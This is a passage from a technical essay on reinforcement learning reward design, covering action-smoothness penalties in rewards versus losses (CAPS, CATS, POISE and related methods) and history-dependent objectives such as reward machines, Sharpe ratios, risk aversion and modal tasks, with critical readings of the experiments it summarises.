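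Sensors contribute as well. If the robot observes its state plus some noise, then over a short step

change in action ≈ J × (change in state + change in noise),

where the matrix J measures how strongly the policy responds to its input. Ahn and colleagues separate two properties of a policy on this basis. Temporal smoothness means that the action changes little along the path the robot actually follows. Spatial smoothness means that it changes little when the input moves slightly in any direction. Without noise only temporal smoothness matters, but noise can push the input in directions the robot never travels.

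### The same term in the reward and in the training loss

A designer can subtract λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² from the reward, which makes the penalty part of the return. Alternatively, the designer can add a similar term to the loss that training minimizes by adjusting the policy network. This term measures the difference between μ(sₜ) and μ(sₜ₊₁), the network's outputs for consecutive states in the training data. It makes the outputs more similar without changing the rewards.

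Suppose a delivery robot can take a winding path worth 10 or a straight path worth 9, and steering along the winding path incurs a total penalty of 2. If the penalty is in the reward, the winding path is worth 8, so the robot goes straight. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the critic's estimate for the winding path is still 10, so the robot takes that path but turns less sharply than it should.

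As with the machine's changeover costs, a penalty in the reward requires the state to include the previous action, whereas a loss term doesn't, because the same network produces both of the outputs being compared. But a policy without memory can't show hysteresis, because it has to respond to a given state in the same way whatever it did before. A reward penalty on the executed actions also applies to the random noise the agent adds to explore, which a loss term can avoid by comparing the outputs before the noise is added.

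Siddharth Mysore and colleagues proposed the best-known loss of this kind in 2021 under the name *conditioning for action policy smoothness* (CAPS). Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

J − λₜ‖μ(sₜ) − μ(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λₛ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖.

Here J is the ordinary objective and s̃ is a random state close to s. The λₜ term encourages temporal smoothness and the λₛ term spatial smoothness.

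Lee and colleagues show that CAPS can smooth too much. They trained agents to follow a point moving along a cosine wave. CAPS cut the average change in action from 0.29 to 0.09, but the average reward fell from −16.6 to −20.7 because the agent no longer kept up with the wave. Their method, Grad-CAPS, instead penalises the second difference of the actions, which is zero when the action changes at a steady rate. It reached a reward of −14.2 with an average change of 0.17.

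Training could still shrink the second difference by making every change smaller. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues divide it by the net movement over the two steps. A change of +15 followed by −10 then scores 25/5 = 5, and so does +3 followed by −2, so only the shape of the zigzag counts. But dividing by a small number is unstable, so their final formula instead multiplies by tanh(1/movement), which can't exceed 1. For a single command between −1 and 1, this factor lies between 0.46 and 1. If we divide both zigzags by 100 to fit the command range, they score 0.25 and 0.05, the same as with no correction. The good results on the cosine wave therefore probably come more from the second difference than from the correction for scale.

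### Early trials of reward penalties

Chen and colleagues tested a reward penalty on simulated driving tasks, where the agent chooses among actions such as accelerating and changing lane. They subtracted 0.05 from the reward each time the action changed, and measured oscillation as the share of steps on which it changed. The penalty reduced oscillation on a two-way road for all three algorithms they tested, but increased it at an intersection. Ahn and colleagues cite this result, along with two later papers, as evidence that reward penalties can increase oscillation when the task reward is sparse, meaning the agent seldom receives any.

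Chen and colleagues conjecture that the penalty distorted the sparse reward and led the agents into a poor local optimum. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that gave up on crossing the intersection could avoid every penalty by repeating one action, and it would then oscillate less. Lack of memory may also have contributed. The standard agents choose actions from the current state, which consists mainly of the positions and movements of vehicles, so the penalty may have acted as noise in their reward.

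Chen and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. A second network takes the state and the previous action as input and outputs a probability μ of repeating that action. Otherwise, the ordinary policy chooses the action. If the ordinary policy would change action 40% of the time, μ = 0.75 reduces this to 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any ordinary policy, some choice of μ makes the combined policy oscillate no more than the ordinary one and earn no less. This is a weak guarantee, because μ = 0 leaves the ordinary policy unchanged and so always meets both conditions. The experiments are better evidence, since the combined policy oscillated less than the standard agents and earned similar returns on four driving tasks and four Atari games.

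Seyde and colleagues tested a reward penalty on the difference between consecutive actions in two simulated walking robots, and stored the previous action in the state. The robots moved more smoothly, but they were only slightly more robust to faulty or delayed sensors, and the four-legged robot could receive less of the original reward.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests how penalties can go wrong when rewards are sparse. Agents with a free choice of commands learned from sparse rewards to balance a pole and to walk. When Seyde and colleagues added a cost on the size of each action, the same agents earned no reward. They learned to keep still because the cost applied at every step, while rewards were very rare. Keeping still also avoids a penalty on the difference between consecutive actions.

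### One loss term with a rising weight

CAPS and several of its successors combine a temporal term with a spatial one. Ahn and colleagues argue that the spatial term is harmful because it discourages the policy from responding to changes in any direction, including those that call for a different action. Their method, *conditioning for action using only temporal smoothness* (CATS), keeps only the temporal term.

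The argument needs some reason to expect that a temporal term will also protect against sensor noise. Write

L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

for the average squared difference between the outputs in a state s and in the next state s′. Now pick a next state and draw two states u and v independently from those that could have come just before it, in proportion to how often they do. Let

L_S = E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖².

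Ahn and colleagues prove that L_S ≤ 2L_T. For a fixed next state s′, let m be the average of μ(u) over the possible previous states. Splitting the squared distance at the mean gives

E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖².

Two independent draws differ by twice the variance on average, so E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2E‖μ(u) − m‖². Substituting this and averaging over next states gives

L_T − ½L_S = E‖m − μ(s′)‖² ≥ 0,

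which is the bound.

Suppose two equally likely states lead to the same next state, and the policy outputs 0 in one, 2 in the other and 1 in the next state. Every step changes the output by 1, so L_T = 1. Two random draws from the earlier states differ half the time, so L_S = ½ × 2² = 2, twice L_T. Minimizing L_T moves the outputs in both earlier states towards the output in the next state, and therefore towards each other, even though L_T doesn't compare them directly.

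The bound does not cover states that are merely close together. If every next state had only one possible predecessor, L_S would be zero for any policy, even one highly sensitive to noise. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it by hypothesizing that nearby states in smooth physical systems often lead to the same next states.

Their measurements support the hypothesis fairly well. They grouped recorded steps that ended in similar states and compared the actions at the start of those steps. For the one-legged hopper trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the squared difference between actions fell from 0.384 without smoothing to 0.006 with CATS. A policy that hardly changes its output anywhere would also do well on this measure. But they also added noise directly to the inputs and found that CATS was about as insensitive to it as several methods with explicit spatial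 terms. The exception was a lunar lander trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the algorithms that reward random behaviour.

The other part of CATS is a schedule that increases the weight on L_T linearly during training, so that it is λk/K at step k of K. The policy can therefore learn to earn rewards while the penalty is weak, before the stronger penalty smooths its behaviour.

Ahn and colleagues compared CATS with an unsmoothed baseline and five rival methods on five simulated tasks, using both PPO and SAC, with ten training runs for each setting. The rivals included CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP (which pulls each action towards a prediction from the previous state) and LipsNet++ (which limits how sharply the network responds to its input). The smoothness score gives more weight to faster oscillations in the actions, and a lower score means smoother actions. The table gives the best rival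 result for return and the best for smoothness, which may come from different methods.

| Setting | Return, no smoothing | Return, CATS | Return, best rival | Score, no smoothing | Score, CATS | Score, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO Ant | 1411 | 2973 | 2807 | 1.464 | 0.127 | 0.266 |
| PPO Hopper | 2658 | 3002 | 3309 | 1.162 | 0.222 | 0.441 |
| PPO LunarLander | 221.2 | 227.2 | 218.1 | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.144 |
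| PPO Pendulum | −217.7 | −183.9 | −175.2 | 0.469 | 0.343 | 0.421 |
| PPO Walker | 3510 | 4071 | 3754 | 1.682 | 0.407 | 0.490 |
| SAC Ant | 3656 | 4251 | 4283 | 2.286 | 0.557 | 1.383 |
| SAC Hopper | 2656 | 3046 | 3014 | 1.507 | 0.259 | 0.655 |
| SAC LunarLander | 275.9 | 278.2 | 275.7 | 0.424 | 0.196 | 0.248 |
| SAC Pendulum | −149.3 | −149.0 | −148.1 | 0.984 | 0.291 | 0.376 |
| SAC Walker | 4189 | 4714 | 4651 | 1.268 | 0.419 | 0.795 |

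CATS reduced the smoothness score by 63% on average and had the highest return in six of the ten settings. Four methods had higher returns than CATS in one setting each: Grad-CAPS on PPO Hopper, CAPS on PPO Pendulum, LipsNet++ on SAC Ant and ASAP on SAC Pendulum. LipsNet++ was smoother than CATS on PPO LunarLander, but its return there was only 134.5. Many of the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs.

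The comparison of smoothness is somewhat biased towards CATS. For CATS and LipsNet++, Ahn and colleagues tried several settings on each task and picked the smoothest one that kept the return close to the unsmoothed level. For the other four methods they used settings from earlier work, which may have been weaker. A separate experiment on Hopper and Walker was fairer because it compared methods at the same level of smoothness. With moderate smoothing, the temporal term of CAPS, its spatial term and LipsNet++ earned similar returns, but with strong smoothing the temporal term kept much more of the return than the other two.

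Raising the weight during training also seems to help. On SAC Ant, the return was 4251 with the rising weight, 2572 with the final weight λ used from the start, and 3129 with λ/2 used throughout. A constant λ/2 has the same average weight over the whole run, so the timing must matter. The rising weight gave a higher return than both constant weights in five of six settings, all except PPO Ant.

On the real arm, CATS held the tip within 10 cm of 72% of the targets, compared with 50% for CAPS and 8% for the unsmoothed policy. Within 5 cm, CATS managed 17%, CAPS 0% and the unsmoothed policy 3%. In ten attempts to place a cube, CATS succeeded five times, CAPS six times and the unsmoothed policy four times. Ahn and colleagues used one trained policy per method on each task, so the ranking of CAPS and CATS could easily change with another policy. The gap between either method and no smoothing on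 the 10 cm test is much less likely to be due to chance.

### First, second and third differences

Ahmed and colleagues put the penalty in the reward and asked how many past actions it should involve. They compared squared penalties on three quantities:

- first difference: aₜ − aₜ₋₁
- second difference: aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂
- third difference, or jerk: aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃

They trained PPO agents on four simulated tasks with five random seeds each and gave every penalty a weight of 0.1. The table shows the mean return, followed by the standard deviation of the jerk, which they used to measure smoothness.

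| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1052; 6.806 | 1977; 8.012 | −6; 0.158 | 204; 2.524 |
| First difference | 990; 2.811 | 1711; 2.565 | −4; 0.144 | 102; 2.224 |
| Second difference | 937; 1.728 | 1577; 2.833 | −5; 0.143 | 185; 1.498 |
| Third difference | 725; 1.443 | 1379; 1.822 | −5; 0.097 | 230; 1.053 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the third difference offers the best trade-off and that smoothness improves with each order of difference. In Hopper, however, actions were smoother with the first difference than with the second.

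A larger problem is the equal weights. Ahmed and colleagues chose them so that differences in scale would not confound the comparison, but equal weights have the opposite effect. If each action contains independent noise of variance σ², the expected penalty before weighting is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients:

- first difference: (1 + 1)σ² = 2σ²
- second difference: (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ²
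- third difference: (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)σ² = 20σ²

The third-difference penalty was therefore ten times as strong against jitter as the first-difference penalty. To penalize jitter as much as a first difference with a weight of 0.1, the second difference would need a weight of about 0.033 and the third a weight of 0.01. The experiment can't show how much of the extra smoothness came from the order of the difference and how much from a heavier penalty.

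No single rescaling would make the penalties equivalent, because they also differ in which movements they discourage. For a command that oscillates with a period of P steps, each additional difference multiplies the squared penalty by 4 sin²(π/P). This factor is 4 when the command alternates at every step, 1 when it repeats every six steps and about 0.27 when it repeats every twelve. Higher-order differences therefore penalize fast shaking more and slow movement less. This is a good reason to consider a third difference, but testing it would require comparing the penalties over a range of weights.

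The choice of measure also favours the third-difference penalty, because the experimenters scored the results by jerk, which that penalty directly targets. The ranking might have been different if they had used the size of each change or the number of reversals.

The third difference made actions smoother, but the mean return fell by 31% on HalfCheetah and by 30% on Hopper. The fall on HalfCheetah is large compared with the variation between seeds, while the one on Hopper could be chance. Ahmed and colleagues don't say whether these returns include the penalty. If they do, the penalty would account for some of the loss. On LunarLander, the mean return rose from 204 to 230, well within the variation between seeds.

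The method also reduced equipment switching by 60% in a simulated two-zone heating and ventilation system. Fewer switches are a practical benefit regardless of how smoothness is measured. The energy savings are inferred from earlier studies of equipment that turns on and off too often.

### Reward penalties against loss penalties

A third place for a smoothness term is the critic. *POISE* examines how far the critic's highest-valued action moves when the state changes. At that action, the slope of the estimated value with respect to the action is zero. After the state changes, the slope at the same action is u. If the curvature of the peak is b, the new highest-valued action lies about u/b away, and keeping the old action would lose about u²/(2b) in estimated value. With u = 1, the highest-valued action moves by about 2 if the peak is flat (b = 0.5), but only by about 0.2 if it is sharp (b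 = 5).

POISE adds a penalty proportional to u²/b to the critic's training loss and leaves the actor's loss unchanged. When there are several motors, it uses a matrix version of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by keeping the slope steady or making the peak sharper. For spatial smoothness, POISE also compares states that differ in randomly chosen directions.

On six simulated tasks with the algorithm TD3, POISE divided the smoothness score by 5.9 on average. The factor was 2.2 for PAVE, an earlier critic-side method, and 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1 for the actor-side methods CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP. With SAC, the factor was 2.3 for POISE and 1.4 for ASAP, which came second. Each TD3 update with POISE took about three to six times as long as without smoothing.

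Penalty strength also complicates this comparison. The experimenters chose the weight for POISE on the same runs that they report, while the rivals kept their published weights. POISE's advantage doesn't depend on that choice, because a single rule for setting the weight, fixed in advance on other runs, gave an average factor of 6.2. But with ten times its published weight, Grad-CAPS nearly matched POISE on Hopper, with a score of 0.576 against 0.561 and a return of 3074 against 3208, and was smoother than POISE on Reacher. POISE kept a clear lead on the other four tasks.

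Returns are harder to compare. In the main TD3 experiment, all five smoothing methods lowered the mean return on Hopper, by 11% to 25%. On five new seeds, the unsmoothed agent's mean return was 2692 rather than 3595, and POISE had a higher mean return of 3504. Five seeds are evidently too few to establish a moderate change in return on this task, which is also a reason to distrust the Hopper returns of Ahmed and colleagues.

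None of these experiments directly compares a reward penalty with a loss penalty. *POISE* compares losses on the actor with losses on the critic. Ahn and colleagues left reward penalties out of their robot experiments to isolate the effect of each loss, and Ahmed and colleagues compared reward penalties only with one another. The case against reward penalties therefore rests mainly on the failures with sparse rewards. A designer might avoid those failures with a schedule like Ahn and colleagues', raising the weight of the reward penalty gradually once the agent has found the reward.

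Whether to penalize action changes in the reward or in the loss should depend on why the designer wants smooth actions. If every change wears the gearbox, that wear matters to the task and belongs in the reward, because the agent can plan to avoid it only if the reward includes it. If the designer only wants to stop a policy from shaking, a loss term is the more natural choice, since it leaves the task's rewards unchanged. A loss term can still lower the return, as CAPS did on the cosine wave, so the designer has to check the return in either case.

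## Interactions that no sum over pairs can express

The penalties on second and third differences in robot control go beyond pairs because they involve three and four consecutive actions, respectively. Expanding (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)² gives a term 2aₜaₜ₋₂, so even with the middle action fixed, the effect of changing the earlier action depends on the later one, and the penalty fails the swap test. Ahmed and colleagues solved this by storing the last three actions in the state. Other preferences need a different kind of memory, and for a few, no record of the run is enough.

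### Rules about three or more steps

Suppose the machine overheats when it runs in the same setting three times in a row, and this costs the owner 1. Compare four runs of three steps:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | AA | AA | −1 |
| B, A, B | BA | AB | 0 |
| A, A, B | AA | AB | 0 |
| B, A, A | BA | AA | 0 |

The runs A,A,A and B,A,B together contain the same pairs at the same positions as A,A,B and B,A,A. Any sum over pairs therefore gives the two groups the same total, but the owner's totals are −1 and 0. At best, pair scores are off by ¼ on each of the four runs. Penalising every AA pair puts A,A,A last, but it also penalises A,A,B, which does no harm.

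Storing the last two settings in the state solves the problem, but the number of memory states grows exponentially with the number of actions stored. With 10 actions, remembering the last four takes 10⁴ = 10,000 memory states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the general growth rate as (|S| + |A|)ᴴ for a history of length H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

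Most rules need much less memory. If a machine has 10 settings, a penalty for using the same setting five times in a row only requires storing the current setting and the length of the current streak, from 1 to 4. That takes 40 memory states, instead of the 10,000 needed to store the last four settings.

To apply the service fee of 4 to any run with more than two changes, the owner can use a counter of changes that stops at three. Remembering only recent actions wouldn't work, because the three changes may be hundreds of steps apart. The counter and the three settings together take 12 memory states, however long the run is. The owner can charge the fee at the third change instead of at the end, which makes no difference without discounting. The run A,B,A,B incurs changeover costs of 1, 3 and 1 plus the fee, for a total of 9.

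### Reward machines

In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a general form for this kind of memory, called a reward machine. It has a finite set of memory states and rules for moving between them. After each step, a labelling function L identifies the relevant events, such as a change of setting. In the definition from *Reward Machines* (2020), the next memory state after u is δᵤ(u, L(s,a,s′)), and u determines the reward function r(s,a,s′) for that step.

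For the service fee, the memory states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each change raises the count by one until it reaches 3. In state 2, the reward function subtracts an extra 4 for a change. The agent has to observe u, just as it had to observe the installed setting to learn the changeover costs.

An ordinary reward on single transitions needs only one memory state. A reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression describes a pattern that can be checked in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory. "The machine has used A exactly as often as B" is not such a pattern, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. If runs last at most 100 steps, though, the difference lies between −100 and 100, so 201 memory states are enough.

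*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two everyday examples. A robot is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and hasn't received it yet. It is rewarded for serving food only if it has washed its hands and done nothing since to make them dirty. A list of recent actions could miss the request or the washing if it happened long ago, but one yes-or-no entry in the state is enough for each rule.

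A designer who writes such a rule knows what the agent has to remember, but if nobody has written the rule down, the agent has to discover this from experience. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* learn a small automaton that recognises the rewarded histories, and add the automaton's current state to their own. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) uses the L* algorithm, which identifies an automaton by testing what reward follows a particular sequence of observations. When actions have random effects, the agent may need many attempts to produce the exact sequence. The method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) also learns which events matter, so it doesn't need to be given a labelling function.

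### Scoring a run by its minimum, maximum or ratio

Some objectives do not simply add rewards together. The speed of a network route depends on its slowest link, so a designer may want to maximise the minimum link speed. Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the mean of its returns divided by their standard deviation. The machine's owner may care only about the most expensive changeover in a run. After a change that costs 3, no later change adds to the cost, so past and future changes interact even when the present setting is fixed.

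Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, turn such problems into ordinary MDPs. Let x₀, x₁, … be the original rewards and f the function that scores a run. At each step, the agent receives the change in the score:

rₜ = f(x₀, …, xₜ) − f(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁).

The intermediate scores cancel, as potentials do, so the new rewards add up to f for the whole run. Bowling and colleagues used the same kind of difference to write any utility as a sum. Nägele and colleagues avoid storing the whole history by adding a summary, h, to the state. This summary contains just enough information to calculate the next difference. For the owner who cares about the most expensive changeover, h is the highest cost so far. The run A,B,A,B has changeover costs of 1, 3 and 1, so the agent is charged 1, then 2, then nothing, which adds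 up to 3.

A two-step problem shows why the agent needs h. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives 0, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The goal is to maximise the expected value of the smaller of the two rewards.

| First reward | Second action | Expected minimum | Expected new reward in step 2 |
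|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | risky | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| −1 | safe | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | risky | −1.1 | −0.1 |

After a 1 the agent should take the risk, because the safe action would certainly lower the minimum to 0. After a −1 it should play safe, because the minimum can no longer rise. This policy has an expected minimum of ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (−1) = −0.15. Nägele and colleagues report −0.5 for an earlier method that lacks the extra state and always plays safe.

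This comparison overstates the value of memory. An agent that ignores the first reward and always takes the risk gets ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (−1.1) = −0.2, so remembering the first reward is worth only 0.05. The rest of the gap seems to come from how the earlier method treats the end of the run. One gets its reported values by assigning the end a value of 0 and including that 0 in the minimum, which makes a reward of 1 look no better than 0.

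### When the summary stays small

The minimum, maximum and product of the rewards each need one stored number. The mean needs two (the sum and the number of steps), and the Sharpe ratio needs three (the mean, the mean of the squares and the number of steps). More generally, Nägele and colleagues show that k + 1 numbers are enough if the score depends on the step count and k running quantities, each of which can be updated from its old value and the new reward. A table may still become large, because even one number can have many values, but a neural network can take the number as an input.

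Discounting two objectives at different rates also needs little memory. Suppose an owner discounts income by 0.9 per step and wear on the machine by 0.99, and weights them equally at the start. After 50 steps, wear counts (0.99/0.9)⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as much as income, so the best action in a given state depends on how long the run has lasted. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* shows that one stored factor per objective is enough to track these weights.

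Diminishing returns can require a little memory or a lot. If n units of a product are worth √n in total, the first unit adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so the state needs only a count. Suppose instead that the owner values variety and scores a run by the number of different settings it uses. The runs A,C,A and C,C,C score 2 and 1, for a total of 3, while A,C,C and C,C,A score 2 each, for a total of 4. Both groups contain the same adjacent pairs, so any sum over those pairs would give them equal totals.

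Rewards of this kind are called submodular, which means that adding an item to a collection never increases the reward by more than adding it to a subset of that collection. The agent generally has to remember which items it already has. For 20 settings there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or about a million, whereas a count of up to 20 units has only 21 values. Sometimes the state already contains this information. For example, a robot that collects cans doesn't need a list of the ones it has picked up if the state shows which cans remain.

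Some scores, such as the median reward, cannot be computed exactly from a summary of fixed size, because later rewards can make almost any earlier reward the middle one. If rewards can take only five values, however, a count of each value is enough to calculate the median.

### Testing the construction on a portfolio

Nägele and colleagues tested the construction by training agents to divide money among 11 sector indices of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. One group of agents maximised the exact Sharpe ratio, and the other maximised an approximation that earlier work had used as a reward for each step. The researchers trained each agent on five years of data, used the following year to select the best of five agents, and tested that agent on the year after. They repeated this for ten different periods.

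| Average Sharpe ratio | Approximate objective | Exact objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Selection year | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The exact objective gave the intended advantage during training, but the advantage disappeared on new data. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible given how far both ratios fell. The experiment is evidence that the construction can optimise a stated objective, but not that it leads to better investments.

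The construction was more useful in search problems, where only the best solution found during a run matters. The agent is rewarded only when it beats its previous best, so it can pass through worse solutions without a penalty and doesn't have to learn when to stop. On a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent with the usual summed reward needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance. But with this construction, learning started slowly in runs of many hundreds of steps, probably because an agent that begins by making the solution worse receives a reward of zero almost throughout.

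### Changing the Bellman equation instead

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards and the state as they are and change how the algorithm combines rewards. The designer supplies an initial value for the end of the run, a rule that updates it with one more reward, and a final formula. For the mean, the initial value is a count of 0 and a sum of 0. Each reward r changes (n, s) to (n + 1, s + r), and the final formula is s/n. If τ(s) stands for these statistics from state s onwards and ▷ for the update rule, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy in a deterministic environment becomes

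τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′).

With the rule r + γτ this is the usual equation, and with max(r, γτ) it gives a discounted maximum.

This equation evaluates a given policy correctly, but choosing the best action is harder because the statistics cover only future rewards. Suppose an agent that maximises its mean reward has received one reward of 0 and can now take either a single 5 or two 4s before the run ends. The 5 has the higher mean if only future rewards count, but over the whole run it gives a mean of 2.5, while the two 4s give 2.67. Planning backwards works if the better future stays better whatever reward comes before it, and the mean doesn't meet this condition. The expected minimum has a similar problem. In the two-step example, an agent that can't see its first reward can't do better than −0.2, whichever Bellman equation it uses.

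Tang and colleagues acknowledge that randomness creates another difficulty. If two independent rewards are each 0 or 2 with equal chances, the minimum of their expected values is 1, but the expected minimum is only 0.5. An algorithm that averages the rewards before taking the minimum therefore optimises the wrong quantity. It can avoid this by tracking the full distribution of the statistics, but Tang and colleagues leave much of the theory for this case to future work.

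They tested their method on the same stock-market task. Over five training runs, it had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92 in the test period, compared with 0.48 ± 0.79 for the construction of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximate objective. The gap between the first two is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft had to maximise its discounted rewards minus their variance. This objective described the task poorly, because a successful landing produces a large reward and a crash produces a large penalty, and both increase the variance. The agent optimised the objective by staying in the air until the run ended.

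### Requirements on a policy

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid observes its position and should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward on states and actions makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

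The smallest case has two states with two actions each, and the agent should take the same action in both. The acceptable policies are 11 and 22, where the digits give the actions taken in the first and second states. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the unacceptable policies 12 and 21 are optimal too. Abel and colleagues prove this for the requirement mentioned earlier, that the agent take different actions in the two states, but swapping the names of the actions in one state turns that requirement into this one.

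They also give an efficient way to check any such requirement in a known environment. Each policy has an expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so the requirement becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities in the rewards. The check only needs to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state. A linear program then finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

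Abel and colleagues applied this method to random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some sets become expressible if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. For example, rewarding action 1 in either state ranks policy 22 below the other three, although it also ranks 11 above 12 and 21.

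If every run passes through both states, adding the previous action to the state makes a suitable reward possible here too. Abel and colleagues exclude this solution because they treat the state space as given. Adding the action also changes what counts as a policy, since the agent can now choose a direction at the start and then stick to it.

Memory does not help if each run passes through only one of the states. Suppose a program decides on one loan application per run, the application is equally likely to come from either of two towns, and the program should treat both towns alike. A single run contains no evidence of what the program would have decided for the other town. A policy's value is the average of the rewards for its decisions in the two towns, so the values of 11 and 22, which treat the towns alike, add up to the same total as those of 12 and 21, which do not, whatever the rewards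 are.

A richer action space solves this. The program could commit to a decision for each town before it observes which town the application comes from, and the reward could then depend on whether the two decisions match. Alternatively, each run could contain one application from each town, with the first decision stored in the state. In both cases, the comparison between towns happens within a single run.

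### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also keep the states fixed and examine risk aversion. Economists often model it with a concave utility, which rises more slowly as the total increases. Suppose an agent values a total reward of G at √G and can choose between a guaranteed reward of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. If its total is 0, the guaranteed reward is worth 2 and the gamble 1.5. If its total is already 16, taking the guaranteed reward is worth √20 ≈ 4.47 and the gamble is worth (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. The best choice therefore depends on the reward collected so far, which the state may not include.

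Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Therefore, no reward on the original states can have a return that is the square root, the logarithm or any other curved function of the original return. They leave open whether the result also holds for smaller discount factors.

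It cannot be dropped entirely. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.1 and there are three possible rewards: 0, 0.4 and 1. All later rewards together are worth at most 0.1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11, so the first step where two sequences differ always decides which is better. Changing 0.4 to 0.5 leaves every ranking the same, but multiplying the old returns by one constant and adding another cannot produce the new returns. This hardly matters in practice, where discount factors are usually above 0.9.

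Nägele and colleagues get around the theorem by adding the total so far to the state. At each step, the agent receives the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. With discounting, the agent also has to know how many steps have passed. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception, a tree-shaped environment where only one path leads to each state and nothing more is earned at the end of a branch. The state then determines the total, so the designer can choose rewards that produce any function of it. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the same rewards would not produce the same behaviour in another environment.

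A penalty on the variance between runs is harder to express, because no single run has such a variance. (The Sharpe ratio in the portfolio experiments is different, since it uses the variation within one run.) As shown earlier, a variance penalty violates the independence axiom, so more memory alone cannot produce the right ranking. A richer action space can still help, because for a penalty weight λ,

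mean of G − λ × variance of G = max over b of E[G − λ(G − b)²].

The agent announces a target b at the start and receives G − λ(G − b)² at the end. The best target is the policy's own expected total, which makes the expected reward equal the original score. In the two-reward example from Bowling and colleagues with a penalty weight of 3, always choosing 1 scores at most 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1 with a target of 1. The optimal policy under this reward is therefore also optimal under the original score. A good policy with a badly chosen target still scores poorly, so the reward ranks policies as the original score does only when each policy uses its best target.

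Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for rules that rank policies by several expected totals, each from a separate reward. If a single reward ranks all policies as the rule does, some weighted sum of the separate rewards must do so too. No single reward can therefore express the rule of maximising the smallest expected total, unless the same total is smallest for every policy. Suppose a delivery service flips a coin each day to decide which of two customers to serve. Each customer gets half the deliveries on average, so the smaller expected total is ½. Scoring each day by its worse-served customer would instead give this policy 0, because each day one of them gets nothing.

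### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call tasks such as "you should always be able to return to the start" modal tasks. The agent must never enter a state from which it can't return, but it doesn't have to go back. They formalise such tasks by letting the reward depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

For any given environment, each modal task can provably be expressed as an ordinary reward. Once the transition probabilities are known, the designer can calculate the modal reward for every state and action and write it in a table. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment has no effect on how policies rank.

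Suppose a robot enters a storeroom and stays there. In one building the door opens from the inside, and in another it doesn't. The robot's states and actions are the same in both buildings, so any reward computed from the run, even one with unlimited memory, must also be the same. But the robot has broken the rule only in the second building. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for their tasks, where a requirement may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

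Adding the type of door to the state would solve this case, since the reward could then penalise entering a room that locks. In general, though, someone has to work out which states the agent can return from. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments that the designer doesn't fully know. Modal tasks may be most useful in those environments. For example, if a simulator understates the danger of a state near a cliff, an agent trained to avoid states it could fall from is safer than one trained only not to fall.

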